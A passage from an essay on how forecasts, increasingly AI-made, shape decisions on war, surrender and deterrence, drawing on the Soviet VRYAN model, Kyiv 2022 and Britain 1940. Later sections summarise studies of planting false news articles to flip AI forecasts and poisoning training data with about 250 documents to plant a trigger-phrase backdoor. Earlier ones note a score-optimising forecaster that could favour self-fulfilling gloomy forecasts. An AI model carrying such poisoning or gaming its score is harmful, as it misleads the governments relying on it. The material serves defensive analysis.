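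If the machine is right, fighting this war and accepting the low offer are each worth about 0 on average to the leader's country. The neighbour is worse off if there is a war, because it ends up with 60 instead of nearly 100. But if the real chance of victory is only 5%, the war is worth −15 to the leader's country, so its optimism has left it worse off than if it had accepted the offer.

How much it matters that others can exploit a leader's deference also depends on who is making the demand. In the example, the leader loses a concession that the neighbour was offering to avoid an attack. People who think the leader has no right to the province may see this as an improvement. However, a defender known to give way to forecasts could lose its own territory.

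### Secrecy, allies and promises to resist

A leader could try to prevent exploitation by keeping secret both the forecast and the rule for using it. The neighbour would have to guess, which creates the risk of war just described. Secrecy also prevents parliament and the public from checking whether the leader ignored a warning. The secrecy may not last, because a leader who accepts poor terms after every bad forecast will eventually reveal the rule.

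An ally can help by raising the forecast chance of victory. If its support would raise that chance from 20% to 50%, the leader can hold out for 30. If there is only an even chance that the ally would fight, the overall chance of victory is 35%, and the leader should accept 15. But the ally may have its own forecasting system, and if it also defers to forecasts of defeat, it may withdraw its support just when the leader needs it. Alliances also have drawbacks for both sides. The leader may have to join the ally's wars, and the ally's promise may encourage the leader to demand more. In the games about Taiwan, American forces suffered heavy losses even when they won.

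A leader can prevent a war by committing in advance to resist an invasion whatever the forecast, even if the country would probably lose. Suppose the neighbour is considering an invasion of territory that the leader already holds and that is worth 100 to each side. The neighbour has an 80% chance of winning, but a determined defence would inflict losses worth 90, so its expected gain from fighting is 80 − 90 = −10. If the leader is certain to resist, the neighbour should not invade. If the leader will surrender the territory because the forecast gives only a 20% chance of holding it, the neighbour can take all 100 without a fight.

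The commitment has to be very convincing. If r is the neighbour's estimate of the chance that the leader will resist, invading is worth:

100(1 − r) − 10r

This is positive whenever r is below about 91%. A leader who will probably resist but might give way after seeing the forecast may not deter the invasion. A government could make its promise to resist more convincing by giving commanders standing orders to fight without waiting for instructions and training reserves to continue if the capital falls.

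If deterrence fails, the country has to fight a war that its leader might have preferred to avoid. Suppose the leader's country would suffer war losses of 60 by defending the territory. With a 20% chance of keeping the territory, fighting is worth −40, compared with 0 for giving it up. The commitment to fight is still worthwhile on average if it cuts the chance of invasion from certainty to below about 71%. But it may also stop the leader from accepting reasonable terms once fighting starts. If the neighbour's war losses were only 20, invading would be worth 60 to it even against resistance, and the commitment would not deter it at all. The country would then fight a war it would probably lose, instead of giving up the territory without one.

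A state could reduce the danger of exploitation by following forecasts of defeat when deciding whether to start a war, but committing in advance to resist an invasion. Its neighbour would have less reason to fear an attack and less to gain from launching one. This policy would be harder to apply to a disputed province, because both governments may claim to be defending it.

### Attacking now for fear of losing later

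Following forecasts can also lead a state to start a preventive war, which is a war that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. In the earlier example of the new aircraft, fighting this year was worth 60 to the neighbour, while waiting meant a settlement worth between 10 and 50.

That example assumed that both sides were sure the aircraft would arrive. Suppose instead that the forecast of decline has only a probability s of being right, and that the two sides always settle in the middle of the bargaining range. The neighbour would then keep 30 of the province next year if the forecast is right and 80 if it is wrong. Leaving aside the value of holding the whole province for one more year, waiting is worth:

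30s + 80(1 − s) = 80 − 50s

This is less than 60 if s is above 40%. So the neighbour could have a reason to attack over a decline that probably won't happen.

The calculation also assumes that the leader would use the new aircraft to demand more. If there is a 70% chance that the aircraft arrive, but only a 50% chance that the leader would then make new demands, the chance of both is 35%, and the neighbour should wait. A government considering a preventive war therefore needs to forecast both how much power its rival will have and what the rival would do with it.

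### The Soviet computer model

In 1979 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began using a computer model to compare Soviet and American power. The most detailed account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government partly declassified in 2015. The board calls the model VRYAN, a Russian acronym for a surprise nuclear missile attack. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might launch such an attack if it gained decisive superiority, and they expected the model to show when that point was approaching.

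VRYAN reportedly combined 40,000 weighted pieces of data on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new information. The state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, labour, natural resources and currency reserves. The model set the total power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it.

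| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| Below 40 | Dangerously inferior |

The Politburo, the committee that ruled the Soviet Union, reportedly received the results every month. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The board says the model was meant to warn when the Soviet Union might be justified in attacking first to forestall an American attack. Another passage mentions an attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40, but censors removed the words introducing it, so readers can't tell whether it describes a plan or one source's opinion.

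The model's main weakness was that it measured American superiority without estimating how likely the United States was to use it to attack. The Soviet Union kept losing ground and broke up in 1991, but the United States never launched a first strike. Soviet leaders who treated the forecast of decline as a forecast of attack could have started a nuclear war to prevent an attack that was not coming. The choice of data was also doubtful, because the factors that decided a war lasting years might matter little in a nuclear exchange lasting hours.

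Nobody has established how much the model influenced Soviet leaders. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board suspected that it appealed to them because almost all had trained as engineers. But the board called its effect on the Politburo's thinking unclear and found no evidence that the military had tied its plans to the score. American intelligence agencies changed their minds about the wider war scare. In 1984 they were confident that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict, but by 1988, according to the board, they accepted in one estimate that the model's results might have contributed to the KGB's sense of urgency.

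The dispute centres on Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons. Some writers believe that Soviet leaders mistook it for preparations for a real attack and came close to striking first. Miles (2020), in *Able Archer 83 and the Myths of the Second Cold War*, argues from East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records that they did not. According to these records, the warning project, usually called RYaN, was still at the research stage. Officials did not settle its list of 292 warning signs until 1986. The signs included unusually full car parks in Washington and the mass slaughter of livestock. Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, thought the project a waste of time. The Politburo's first two meetings after the exercise dealt mainly with domestic matters.

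The two accounts may partly describe different things, since the KGB could have used a model of national power from 1979 while its experts were still arguing over the list of warning signs. But Miles has the stronger evidence about the exercise, because it includes records from the services developing the project. National Security Archive (2018) publishes Soviet documents suggesting that senior officials feared a Western first strike, but it too finds no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent. The fear was probably real, but it remains unproven that a computer nearly started a nuclear war.

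The people collecting the data may also have made the danger look greater than it was. In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer cite the KGB defector Oleg Gordievsky, who said that officers abroad had to report alarming signs even when they doubted them. Moscow then became more worried and demanded more reports. A ministry that tells its embassies to look only for signs of defeat could produce the same effect in a modern forecasting system, however good the software is.

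If the score of 40 really was a trigger for war, it was a poor deterrent, because the Americans didn't know about it. A government that knew its rival might attack after falling below a certain score would have a reason to slow its build-up or cancel provocative exercises. The board complained that American intelligence had not prompted commanders to reconsider how their exercises looked from Moscow.

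### Minutes to decide

A leader planning an attack in May has time to question a forecast. The board estimated that Soviet leaders would usually have had no more than ten minutes to choose a response after confirming that American missiles were on their way. They would have had to consult one another and issue orders in that time, perhaps while moving to a bunker.

With so little time, leaders may forget that most alarms about rare events are false, even when the warning system is reliable. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and a system detects 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm on one peaceful day in 1,000. When an alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is only about 1%. If a second system with the same accuracy also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent, the chance rises to about 91%. The second alarm adds much less evidence if both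 systems rely on the same satellite. Spending a few minutes checking a separate source could therefore help more than slightly improving the first system.

AI could make the calculation faster without leaving leaders more time to think. Assaad and Williams (2026) point out in *Technology and tactics* that military systems often can't be tested under realistic conditions until someone has to act on their output. They also worry about how such systems affect deterrence, citing a 2020 war game in which AI systems were poor at understanding human signals meant to deter, which made escalation more likely. In Payne's simulated crises, one model became far more aggressive when it faced a deadline. This is another reason for caution, although the simulations tested models as players rather than as warning systems.

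Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes see a more useful role for AI. In a policy brief collected in Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, they argue that it could help leaders recognise when an enemy is acting out of fear, and how their own actions may have caused that fear. They illustrate this with thought experiments about Able Archer and the Cuban Missile Crisis, which show how AI might help but don't establish that it does.

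Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US air forces in Europe, faced this problem during the real exercise in 1983. He learned that Soviet air forces had gone on heightened alert and recommended against raising American readiness in response. The board thought his decision was right but lucky, since nobody had told him what the Soviet alert might mean. It recommended that analysts estimate both the probability of each explanation and the harm of wrongly rejecting it. Suppose analysts had given an 80% chance that the Soviet alert was a bluff and a 20% chance that it came from real fear. Raising American readiness might have gained little against a bluff but could have started a war if the fear was real, so it could have been better to act on the less likely explanation.

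Leaders also depend less on a forecast if their forces can survive a first strike, because they can wait to see whether missiles land. A president who is confident that enough submarines will survive doesn't have to decide within ten minutes whether a 91% warning is right. In another of the briefs, Benjamin Zala recommends that governments limit what they use AI-assisted warnings for and prioritize uses such as working out how forces can evade an attack and verifying arms control agreements.

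## Surrender, resistance and forecasts that help bring defeat about

A leader who cancels a planned attack on a neighbour keeps the army, the capital and the option of attacking next year, but a leader who surrenders may lose all three. An invader can disarm the army, arrest its officers and install a new government within days, so a leader who surrenders because of a mistaken forecast can't reverse the decision. The side considering surrender often didn't start the war, and it may be occupied if it stops fighting.

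Because surrender is hard to reverse, a low chance of success doesn't always justify surrendering at once. Suppose an invaded country values independence at 100 and occupation at 0, whether occupation follows surrender or defeat. Fighting to the end subtracts 20 from either value, so the country should be willing to do it if its chance of holding out is above 20%. Its forecasting system estimates that chance at 15%, which gives fighting to the end an expected value of −5.

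But the 15% may be an average of two very different cases. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the invading army is badly led, which would give the defenders a 45% chance of holding out, and a 75% chance that it is competent, which would give them only 5%. A week of fighting would cost 2 and show which is true. If the leader fights for a week and then continues only against a badly led army, resisting is worth:

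0.25 × (45 − 20) + 0.75 × (−2) = 4.75

Fighting for the week is therefore better than surrendering immediately, provided the invader would still accept a surrender a week later. If a week of resistance made the occupation worse by more than about 6, the leader should surrender at once. The leader must also be willing to stop fighting when the news is bad, and many leaders aren't.

### Two correct forecasts

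A forecast of defeat can make defeat more likely. Soldiers who expect to lose may desert, and allies may withhold weapons. A forecast is self-affecting if publishing it changes the chance of what it predicts. In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton gave the example of a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear that it is about to fail.

Suppose an invaded country has a 40% chance of holding out until the end of the year if its allies send arms, and a 10% chance if they don't. The allies worry about their weapons falling into enemy hands, so they will send them only if the published forecast is at least 30%.

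| Published chance of holding out | Allies send arms? | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Yes | 40% |
| 30% | Yes | 40% |
| 20% | No | 10% |
| 10% | No | 10% |

A forecast of either a 40% or a 10% chance of holding out would be correct if the forecaster published it. If a hundred countries in this position received the 10% forecast, about ten would hold out, compared with about forty if they all received the 40% forecast. The forecaster would be perfectly calibrated in both cases, so calibration gives it no reason to choose one forecast over the other, even though about thirty more countries would hold out under the 40% forecast.

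The Brier score favours the wrong one of the two forecasts. A correct forecast of p has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for the 40% forecast and 0.09 for the 10% one. Lower is better, so a forecaster who cared only about the score would publish 10%, because the outcome is easier to predict when the country has no arms. A system trained only on past events couldn't learn to do this, but one that kept learning from the results of its own published forecasts might.

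Computer scientists call this problem performative prediction, a term Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. In their terms, a prediction is stable if it is the best one for the outcomes it produces, and optimal if it has the lowest error once its own effects are included. In the example, both forecasts are stable, but only the 10% forecast is optimal. A government that wants to survive should not want its forecaster to be optimal in this sense, which concerns only error.

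Sometimes no published forecast is correct. Suppose the allies instead send arms only to countries in serious trouble, meaning those with a forecast below 30%. Any forecast of 30% or more would leave the country without arms and with a 10% chance of avoiding defeat, while any lower forecast would bring the arms and raise the chance to 40%. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a correct public forecast does exist if people's response changes gradually with the forecast instead of jumping at a threshold. For example, if the country's real chance fell steadily from 40% when the published forecast was zero to 10% when it was 100%, a forecast of about 31% would be correct.

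A forecaster could look for a forecast that comes true or publish whichever one has the best consequences. Zezulka and Genin reject both approaches for public services such as job training and hospital care in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*. Looking for a forecast that comes true ignores its purpose, which is to help someone decide what to do. Choosing a forecast for its consequences builds the forecaster's values into the number, so people with other values can't use it. In the example, a forecaster who wants the country to survive would publish 40%. An ally that cares more about keeping its weapons would learn little from this number and would trust the forecaster less next time.

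### Conditional forecasts and their limits

Zezulka and Genin recommend predicting what would happen under each available decision. For the invaded country, the forecaster would publish two forecasts, 40% if the allies send arms and 10% if they don't. Both can be correct whatever the allies decide, and allies with different priorities can use the same forecasts.

The pair also shows that the allies were using a bad rule. They asked whether the country was likely enough to survive, when they should have asked how much difference their weapons would make. Under that rule, they would arm a country with an 80% chance of holding out with or without the weapons, but not one whose chance the weapons would raise from 5% to 25%. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes the same confusion in courts, schools and hospitals, where institutions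 test a system's accuracy without checking whether using it improves anyone's life. It cites an observational study suggesting that a Wisconsin system for identifying pupils at risk of dropping out had little or no effect on their success.

Conditional forecasts, however, are harder to make than ordinary ones. Zezulka and Genin describe a program that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients were less likely to die if they had asthma. This was because doctors had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the program to decide whom to send home would have discharged some of the people who most needed treatment. A system that learned from past wars could likewise rate a small state as safe because a powerful ally had always protected it. If the ally believed the rating and withdrew its protection, the state would no longer be safe.

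Estimates of how much arms help have a similar weakness. The arms will look more effective than they were if allies mostly armed countries they expected to survive, and useless if they mostly armed countries in desperate trouble. Nobody can check both the forecast with arms and the forecast without them, because the allies either send the arms or don't.

Publishing the pair may also change the numbers in it. If soldiers read about the 10% before any weapons arrive and some desert, the chance of holding out with arms might drop from 40% to 25%. The forecaster could give the allies one forecast that assumes the pair stays secret and another that assumes it leaks. But newspapers would probably print only the lowest number, and so would an enemy trying to get the country to surrender.

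### Kyiv in February 2022

American intelligence agencies correctly predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but misjudged what would happen next. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026) reports that in November 2021 General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and his colleagues were sure that the Ukrainians would fight hard. But they had doubts about President Volodymyr Zelensky's leadership and thought Russia's advantage in troops and weapons meant that Kyiv would eventually fall. When the invasion began on 24 February, some American officials thought the city might fall quickly.

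Experts outside the government were often more confident. *The Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), by Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien, describes a consensus that Russia would win quickly and decisively. The study draws on a database of 181 analyses and news articles (full text reposted by The Republic of Agora, 2024). One analyst thought Russia could devastate Ukraine's forces in the east within 40 minutes. In November 2021, CSIS, which later published the study, ran an article predicting that Russian forces would probably overrun Kyiv within hours if they invaded. Two weeks before the invasion, Milley reportedly told members of Congress that the city could fall in 72 hours. At a hearing in May 2022, Senator Angus King said officials had told senators to expect Kyiv to fall in three days and Ukraine in two weeks.

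Soon after the invasion began, the US government reportedly asked Zelensky to leave Kyiv. According to an Associated Press story carried by NBC Bay Area, he replied, "The fight is here; I need ammunition, not a ride." The quotation is from one unnamed American intelligence official, so the exact words are uncertain, but Zelensky did stay. Joe Biden then ordered the release of up to $350 million more in weapons, according to CBS News.

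If Zelensky had deferred to the forecast and left, he might have helped make it come true. Six months earlier, President Ashraf Ghani had fled Kabul, and the Taliban had entered the city the same day. Ukraine's army was in much better condition than Afghanistan's and might have fought on without its president. But if he had left and Kyiv had fallen in three days, almost everyone would have concluded that the forecast was right, and few would have asked how much his departure had contributed. Zelensky stayed, and Russian forces retreated from the Kyiv area after a few weeks of fighting.

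Ukraine's allies faced the decision described in the example of the two forecasts. Andriy Melnyk, Ukraine's ambassador in Berlin, said Germany's finance minister, Christian Lindner, had told him that Ukraine had "only a few hours" left (Ukrainska Pravda, 2022). Melnyk said this was why Lindner opposed both sending arms and cutting Russia off from the SWIFT bank messaging system. The finance ministry denied the accusation (Kyiv Independent, *Ambassador says German minister was against helping Ukraine*). Two days after the invasion began, Germany agreed to send anti-tank weapons and anti-aircraft missiles.

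Cohen and O'Brien argue that pessimism about Ukraine had also limited military aid before the war. For years, some analysts had publicly opposed sending important weapons because they expected Russia to win before the weapons could make much difference. After the invasion, some governments held back advanced weapons partly because they doubted that the Ukrainians could use them, or thought Russia would overrun the country first. How much of the delay the forecasts caused is hard to say, because Biden was also determined to avoid a direct war with Russia, which would have given him reason for caution even with a better forecast.

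Ukraine has lost an enormous number of lives by resisting. A faster Russian victory might have meant fewer deaths in battle, but Russia planned to remove the government, and its troops killed hundreds of civilians in Bucha, outside Kyiv, while occupying the town for about a month. Renic, writing about the just war requirement of a reasonable chance of success, treats Ukraine as a case in which analysts overrated Russia and wrongly pushed the country under attack to seek peace.

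Zelensky did not judge everything better than the Americans did. On 12 January William Burns, the director of the CIA, told him in Kyiv that Russia planned to attack from Belarus and seize the airport at Hostomel, northwest of the capital, to fly in troops. Zelensky did not want to order a full mobilisation, because he worried that it would set off an economic panic and give Vladimir Putin an excuse to claim that Ukraine was provoking a war. These were reasonable concerns about a forecast that could affect its own outcome, but the invasion came much as Burns had described. Burns's warning was more useful than a probability of defeat, because the Ukrainians could act on it by defending the airport.

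### Why the forecasts for Ukraine failed

In a foreword to Cohen and O'Brien's study, which NIPP's *Documentation* (2024) reprints, the historian Hew Strachan blames several untested assumptions. Analysts compared the two armies on paper, where Russia had 900,000 active troops and Ukraine 209,000. They gave much less weight to the size of the invasion force, which had about 175,000 soldiers to cover a front of roughly 1,000 kilometres. Russia also had 1,857 combat aircraft to Ukraine's 160, but its air force failed to destroy Ukraine's air defences.

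Information about the Ukrainians' ability to fight didn't reach the people making the forecasts. British instructors had spent years training Ukrainian troops, but the British government filed the instructors' reports as records of cooperation with a partner and didn't use them to assess Ukraine's readiness for war. Cohen and O'Brien found that 10 to 20 analysts dominated public discussion. Nearly all specialized in the Russian military, and they often cited one another. The 181 analyses therefore gave policymakers much less evidence than 181 independent analyses would have.

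Some of these analysts blame Russia's plan for the failure of their forecasts. A podcast discussion described by CNAS (2022) covered corruption and false reporting in the Russian army, and a war plan that ignored Russia's own doctrine and basic principles such as having a single commander. Cohen and O'Brien reply that a better plan would not have fixed the army's supply problems or protected its armoured columns from ambush. They also reject the defence that an unlikely outcome happened to occur, because the analysts had not presented Ukrainian success as a real possibility. This criticism is fair to people who expressed near certainty, but would not be to someone who had given Kyiv a 20% chance of holding out.

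A language model asked for a forecast in February 2022 might have done no better, because its searches would have found the same analyses. Starting from past wars might have helped. In Lindley and Schildkraut's data, much stronger attackers have a poor record after 1945, which should have made anyone hesitate to predict victory in three days.

### Britain in May 1940

Britain's leaders also had a written forecast when they considered seeking peace in 1940. From 26 to 28 May, with France close to defeat, the war cabinet debated whether to ask about terms through still-neutral Italy. The foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wanted to find out whether Hitler would leave Britain independent. Winston Churchill, prime minister for little more than two weeks, thought that even asking would weaken the country's will to fight. He also argued that Britain would get no worse terms if it fought on and lost.

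The Chiefs of Staff, who headed the army, navy and air force, had already prepared a paper, "British Strategy in a Certain Eventuality", on fighting alone if France fell. They thought Britain would have no chance of success without full economic and financial support from the United States. In a second paper, they judged that the navy and air force together should be able to prevent a serious invasion as long as the air force survived. If Germany gained complete control of the air, the navy could hold off an invasion only for a while, and the army would be too weak to defeat a large force once it had landed.

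Neither paper gave a probability, but both made the conditions for survival clear. Ministers could see that they needed to build fighters and win American help. Churchill's question for the second paper was less balanced. It compared fighting on with terms that would disarm Britain and put it at Germany's mercy, while Halifax was asking about terms that might not. Choosing which settlement to compare with fighting can influence the decision as much as changing the forecast.

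The Chiefs' forecast of how Britain might eventually win was poor. They expected blockade and bombing to cause serious shortages in Germany by 1941, but the German economy was much stronger than they thought. The historian David Reynolds has called the decision to keep fighting the right policy for the wrong reasons. Britain survived 1940 without a major ally in Europe, but victory required the Soviet Union and the United States to enter the war.

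American help depended partly on forecasts of whether Britain would survive. Joseph Kennedy, the US ambassador in London, expected Britain to lose. In July President Franklin Roosevelt sent the lawyer William Donovan to make a separate assessment, and Donovan reported that Britain could hold out if it received help. In September Roosevelt agreed to send fifty old destroyers in return for the use of British bases. Other evidence, including Britain's attack on the French fleet in July, also influenced him. But he would have had less reason to send the ships if he had relied only on Kennedy's forecast.

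### Fighting on after defeat was foreseeable

Leaders have also refused to give up when their own generals thought the war was lost. On 8 August 1918 the Allies broke through the German lines near Amiens, in northern France. Erich Ludendorff, who effectively directed Germany's war effort, later called that day the black day of the German army. Within a week, Germany's leaders had agreed that they could no longer win by attacking. But they decided to delay peace talks until after the army's next success in the west, which never came. On 29 September Ludendorff demanded an immediate armistice, and the fighting ended on 11 November. Around two million soldiers on both sides were killed, wounded or captured between the battle and the armistice.

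Waiting for one more success before negotiating can seem sensible, but the success has to be very likely. Suppose the terms available today are worth 30. A successful battle would raise them to 60, a failure would lower them to 10, and fighting on would cost 20. If the chance of success is p, fighting on is worth:

60p + 10(1 − p) − 20 = 50p − 10

This is better than settling today only if p is above 80%. Nobody knows what terms the Allies would have offered in August 1918, but Germany then still had its allies and an army deep inside France. By November it had lost most of that bargaining power.

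The strategist Fred Iklé tried to explain such delays in *Every War Must End* (1971). He argued that governments plan their campaigns in detail but give much less thought to how fighting will lead to an acceptable peace. People who propose ending a war also risk being called traitors, while those who prolong a hopeless one can present themselves as patriots, even though they may do the country more harm. A machine forecast could help because an official could show the cabinet an 80% chance of defeat without being the first to predict it, though someone would still have to propose surrender.

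Hein Goemans offered a different explanation in *War and Punishment* (2000). A democratic leader who loses a war will probably lose office but can expect to be safe afterwards. A dictator with firm control may survive a modest defeat. Leaders of partly repressive governments have the strongest reason to gamble for resurrection by fighting on, because even a modest defeat could lead to exile, prison or death.

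Goemans places Germany's wartime government in this last group. Its leaders turned to unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917, despite the risk of bringing the United States into the war, and to huge offensives in the spring of 1918. When Ludendorff suddenly demanded an armistice, he also wanted a new government with parliamentary support to negotiate it, so that civilian politicians would take the blame. His demand therefore may not count against the theory. If Goemans is right, offering a losing leader a safe retirement may do more to end a war than improving the forecast.

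Japan's leaders delayed even longer in 1945. In February Fumimaro Konoe, who had been prime minister when the trainees presented their forecast in 1941, told Emperor Hirohito that defeat was inevitable and urged him to end the war. Hirohito replied that this would be difficult without another military success. In the following months American firebombs killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night, and the battle of Okinawa killed roughly 100,000 Japanese soldiers and perhaps as many civilians. The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August killed more than 100,000 people.

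By the summer of 1945, Japan's commanders no longer expected to win the war. They hoped to inflict such heavy losses on an American invasion that Washington would offer better terms. On 9 August, after the bombing of Hiroshima and the Soviet Union's entry into the war, the six-member council that directed the war was still divided over the terms of surrender. All six wanted to preserve the throne. Three would have surrendered on that condition alone, while the others also wanted limits on any occupation and the right for Japan to disarm its own forces and try its own war criminals. Hirohito sided with the first three.

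It isn't clear that the deaths after February gained Japan anything. Japan did keep its emperor, but some American officials had favoured this for their own reasons, including the hope that he would order his armies to stop fighting. Konoe's forecast of defeat was correct, and Hirohito did not clearly dispute it. But he needed an estimate of the chance that one more battle would improve the terms, and of how many people would die while he waited.

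### Resisters who did not survive

The best-known stories of leaders who defied a forecast of defeat are about countries that survived. Suppose a hundred invaded countries each receive an accurate forecast of a 20% chance of holding out, and all of them resist. About twenty will survive, and people in each can truthfully say that the experts expected defeat. A leader who knows only those twenty stories might conclude that such forecasts are usually wrong, even though all hundred were accurate.

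Failed resistance can be catastrophic. Paraguay went to war with Brazil and Argentina in the 1860s, and its president, Francisco Solano López, kept fighting until Brazilian soldiers killed him in 1870. Historians disagree about the death toll, but some estimate that more than half the population died. In August 1944 the Polish underground army rose against the Germans in Warsaw, expecting to hold the city only briefly before Soviet forces arrived. The Soviet army did not take the city, and the Poles surrendered after 63 days. Between 150,000 and 200,000 civilians died, and the Germans then destroyed most of what remained of Warsaw.

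Cases of quick surrender can be just as misleading. Denmark surrendered to Germany within hours in April 1940 and suffered far less destruction than Poland, but it regained its independence in 1945 because other countries had kept fighting. If they had all surrendered too, surrender would have looked much worse.

Finland resisted a much stronger enemy and then settled before its army collapsed. When the Soviet Union invaded in November 1939, it set up a puppet government to install in Helsinki. Finnish resistance helped persuade Moscow to drop that government and negotiate with the real one. In March 1940, with the army close to exhaustion and little prospect of enough foreign help, Finland's leaders accepted peace terms. The war had lasted 105 days and killed about 25,000 Finns. Finland gave up about a tenth of its territory under terms harsher than the Soviet demands it had refused before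 the war, but it remained independent.

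## Manipulated forecasts

The more weight a leader gives to a forecast, the more an enemy can gain by changing it. Suppose an honest forecast would give the leader a 60% chance of taking the province. The neighbour knows this but makes the ministry's system report 20%. The leader's own estimate is still 70%, and the leader averages it with the reported 20% in log-odds. The table shows the smallest settlement the leader would accept instead of attacking, and how much the neighbour saves by offering exactly that.

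| Weight on the machine | Honest forecast of 60% | Manipulated forecast of 20% | Neighbour's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 48 | 40 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 23 | 22 |
| 0.8 | 42 | 8 | 34 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

A government that would give an honest machine a weight of 0.8 should therefore give less to one that an enemy can influence.

### Too gloomy or too hopeful

An enemy that wants a surrender will try to make its opponent's forecast too gloomy. In August 1812 the British general Isaac Brock faced a larger American force at Detroit. He let the Americans capture a misleading letter suggesting that thousands of Native American warriors could join him, and he dressed militiamen in the uniforms of regular soldiers. The American commander, William Hull, surrendered the fort almost without a fight. A court martial later sentenced Hull to death, though President James Madison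 spared him.

An enemy that wants to be attacked will make itself look weak. In 1805 Napoleon gave up the high ground near Austerlitz and showed an interest in peace talks. The Russians and Austrians attacked, and he broke through the centre of their line.

The neighbour in the example would usually prefer the leader to see a forecast of defeat. If the leader's true chance of winning is 20%, an attack leaves the neighbour with 60 on average, while a settlement worth 30 to the leader leaves it with 70. The neighbour should invite an attack only if defeating the leader would bring it some further gain. If destroying the leader's army were worth another 30 to the neighbour, the attack would be worth 84 to it on average. A leader who has just received both an offer and a forecast of defeat therefore has some reason to check whether the neighbour influenced the forecast.

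### Staged armies and planted news

Operation Fortitude, the best-known military deception of the Second World War, changed Germany's forecast of where the Allies would attack. Before the Normandy landings in June 1944, the Allies tried to convince Germany that the main invasion would land near Calais. They invented an army group in south-east England under General George Patton, and supported the story with dummy landing craft, fake radio traffic and reports from double agents. Three days after the landings, Juan Pujol, a double agent the Germans trusted, told them that Normandy was a diversion. Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks.

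German commanders already considered a landing at Calais likely because it was the shortest crossing, so Fortitude only partly explains their mistake. But German intelligence also thought it had several sources in Britain that confirmed one another. In fact, British officers controlled practically all of them.

Repeated staged activity can also lead an observer to dismiss a real threat. Egypt repeatedly massed troops near the Suez Canal in 1973. Israel partly mobilised in May, at considerable expense, and no attack came. In October Egypt disguised its preparations for an attack as another exercise. A system trained on the earlier build-ups would have had good statistical grounds for rating this one harmless.

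Planting a news story costs much less than moving an army. Most AI forecasting systems search the news before they answer, and in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) measured how much a single false article can change their forecasts. They used 183 questions about share prices and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and the economy. For each question, another model wrote a plausible news article about an invented event. The article contained no instructions to the forecaster and did not state the answer.

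When the researchers placed the article among the five passages that a simple system read, it reversed 74% of the prediction-market forecasts that had pointed the other way (88% for politics and 51% for sports). Without the article, only 5% of such forecasts reversed. A genuine article in the same position changed only 17% of forecasts, compared with 52% for the false one, so the invented event mattered much more than the presence of new text.

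A false article does no harm if the system never finds it. Zhang and Stadie therefore added the articles to an archive of real news and let three systems search for themselves. One searched once. The other two were rebuilt versions of leading commercial forecasters, the AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok system, which run many searches and combine several forecasts. On political questions the results were:

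| System | Found the false article | Reversed opposing forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Single search | 33% | 31% |
| AIA Forecaster | 98% | 63% |
| Grok system | 97% | 74% |

The thorough searching that helps these systems forecast well also makes them more likely to find the false article. However, each archive held only two weeks of news, so a planted article might be harder to find on the open web. The rebuilt systems also left out some parts of the commercial ones. The effect was weaker for longer-range forecasts. On a separate set of share-price questions, the article reversed 72% of the simple system's opposing forecasts for the next 7 days but 54% of those for the next 30. Zhang and Stadie did not test forecasts as far ahead as one made in May about December.

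Repeating a false story may make it more convincing. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026), one planted article moved 56% of a small model's forecasts across the 50% line, and ten moved 89%. Labelling the articles as the work of a major news agency or an obscure blog made almost no difference, although the source is one of the first things a human analyst would check. The models tested were weak forecasters. Even without false articles, the best of them had a Brier score of 0.184, worse than the 0.127 it would have got by always giving the average frequency. But Zhang and Stadie's results show that much stronger models are also vulnerable to false information.

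### Training data and suppliers

An enemy could also try to influence a model's training text. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. The number needed hardly changed as the models got larger. The experiment doesn't show that anyone could do something subtler, such as making a model slightly too pessimistic about one country's army.

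The company that supplies a forecasting model can manipulate its forecasts directly. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to governments around the world. The buyers chose Crypto AG partly because they trusted a company from a neutral country. A government that rents a foreign forecasting model takes a similar risk, since the supplier could change the model in any update.

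The ministry's accuracy records might not reveal the change. A supplier could leave thousands of forecasts about elections and ceasefires alone and alter only the one about the province. Even large-scale manipulation can be hard to see in an average. In Zhang and Stadie's share-price test, the simple systems predicted the direction correctly 48% of the time without false articles and 52% with them. But their accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the false article pointed the wrong way, and rose from 46% to 86% when it happened to point the right way. The false articles were right about half the time, so the two effects largely cancelled out.

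### Bets on the war

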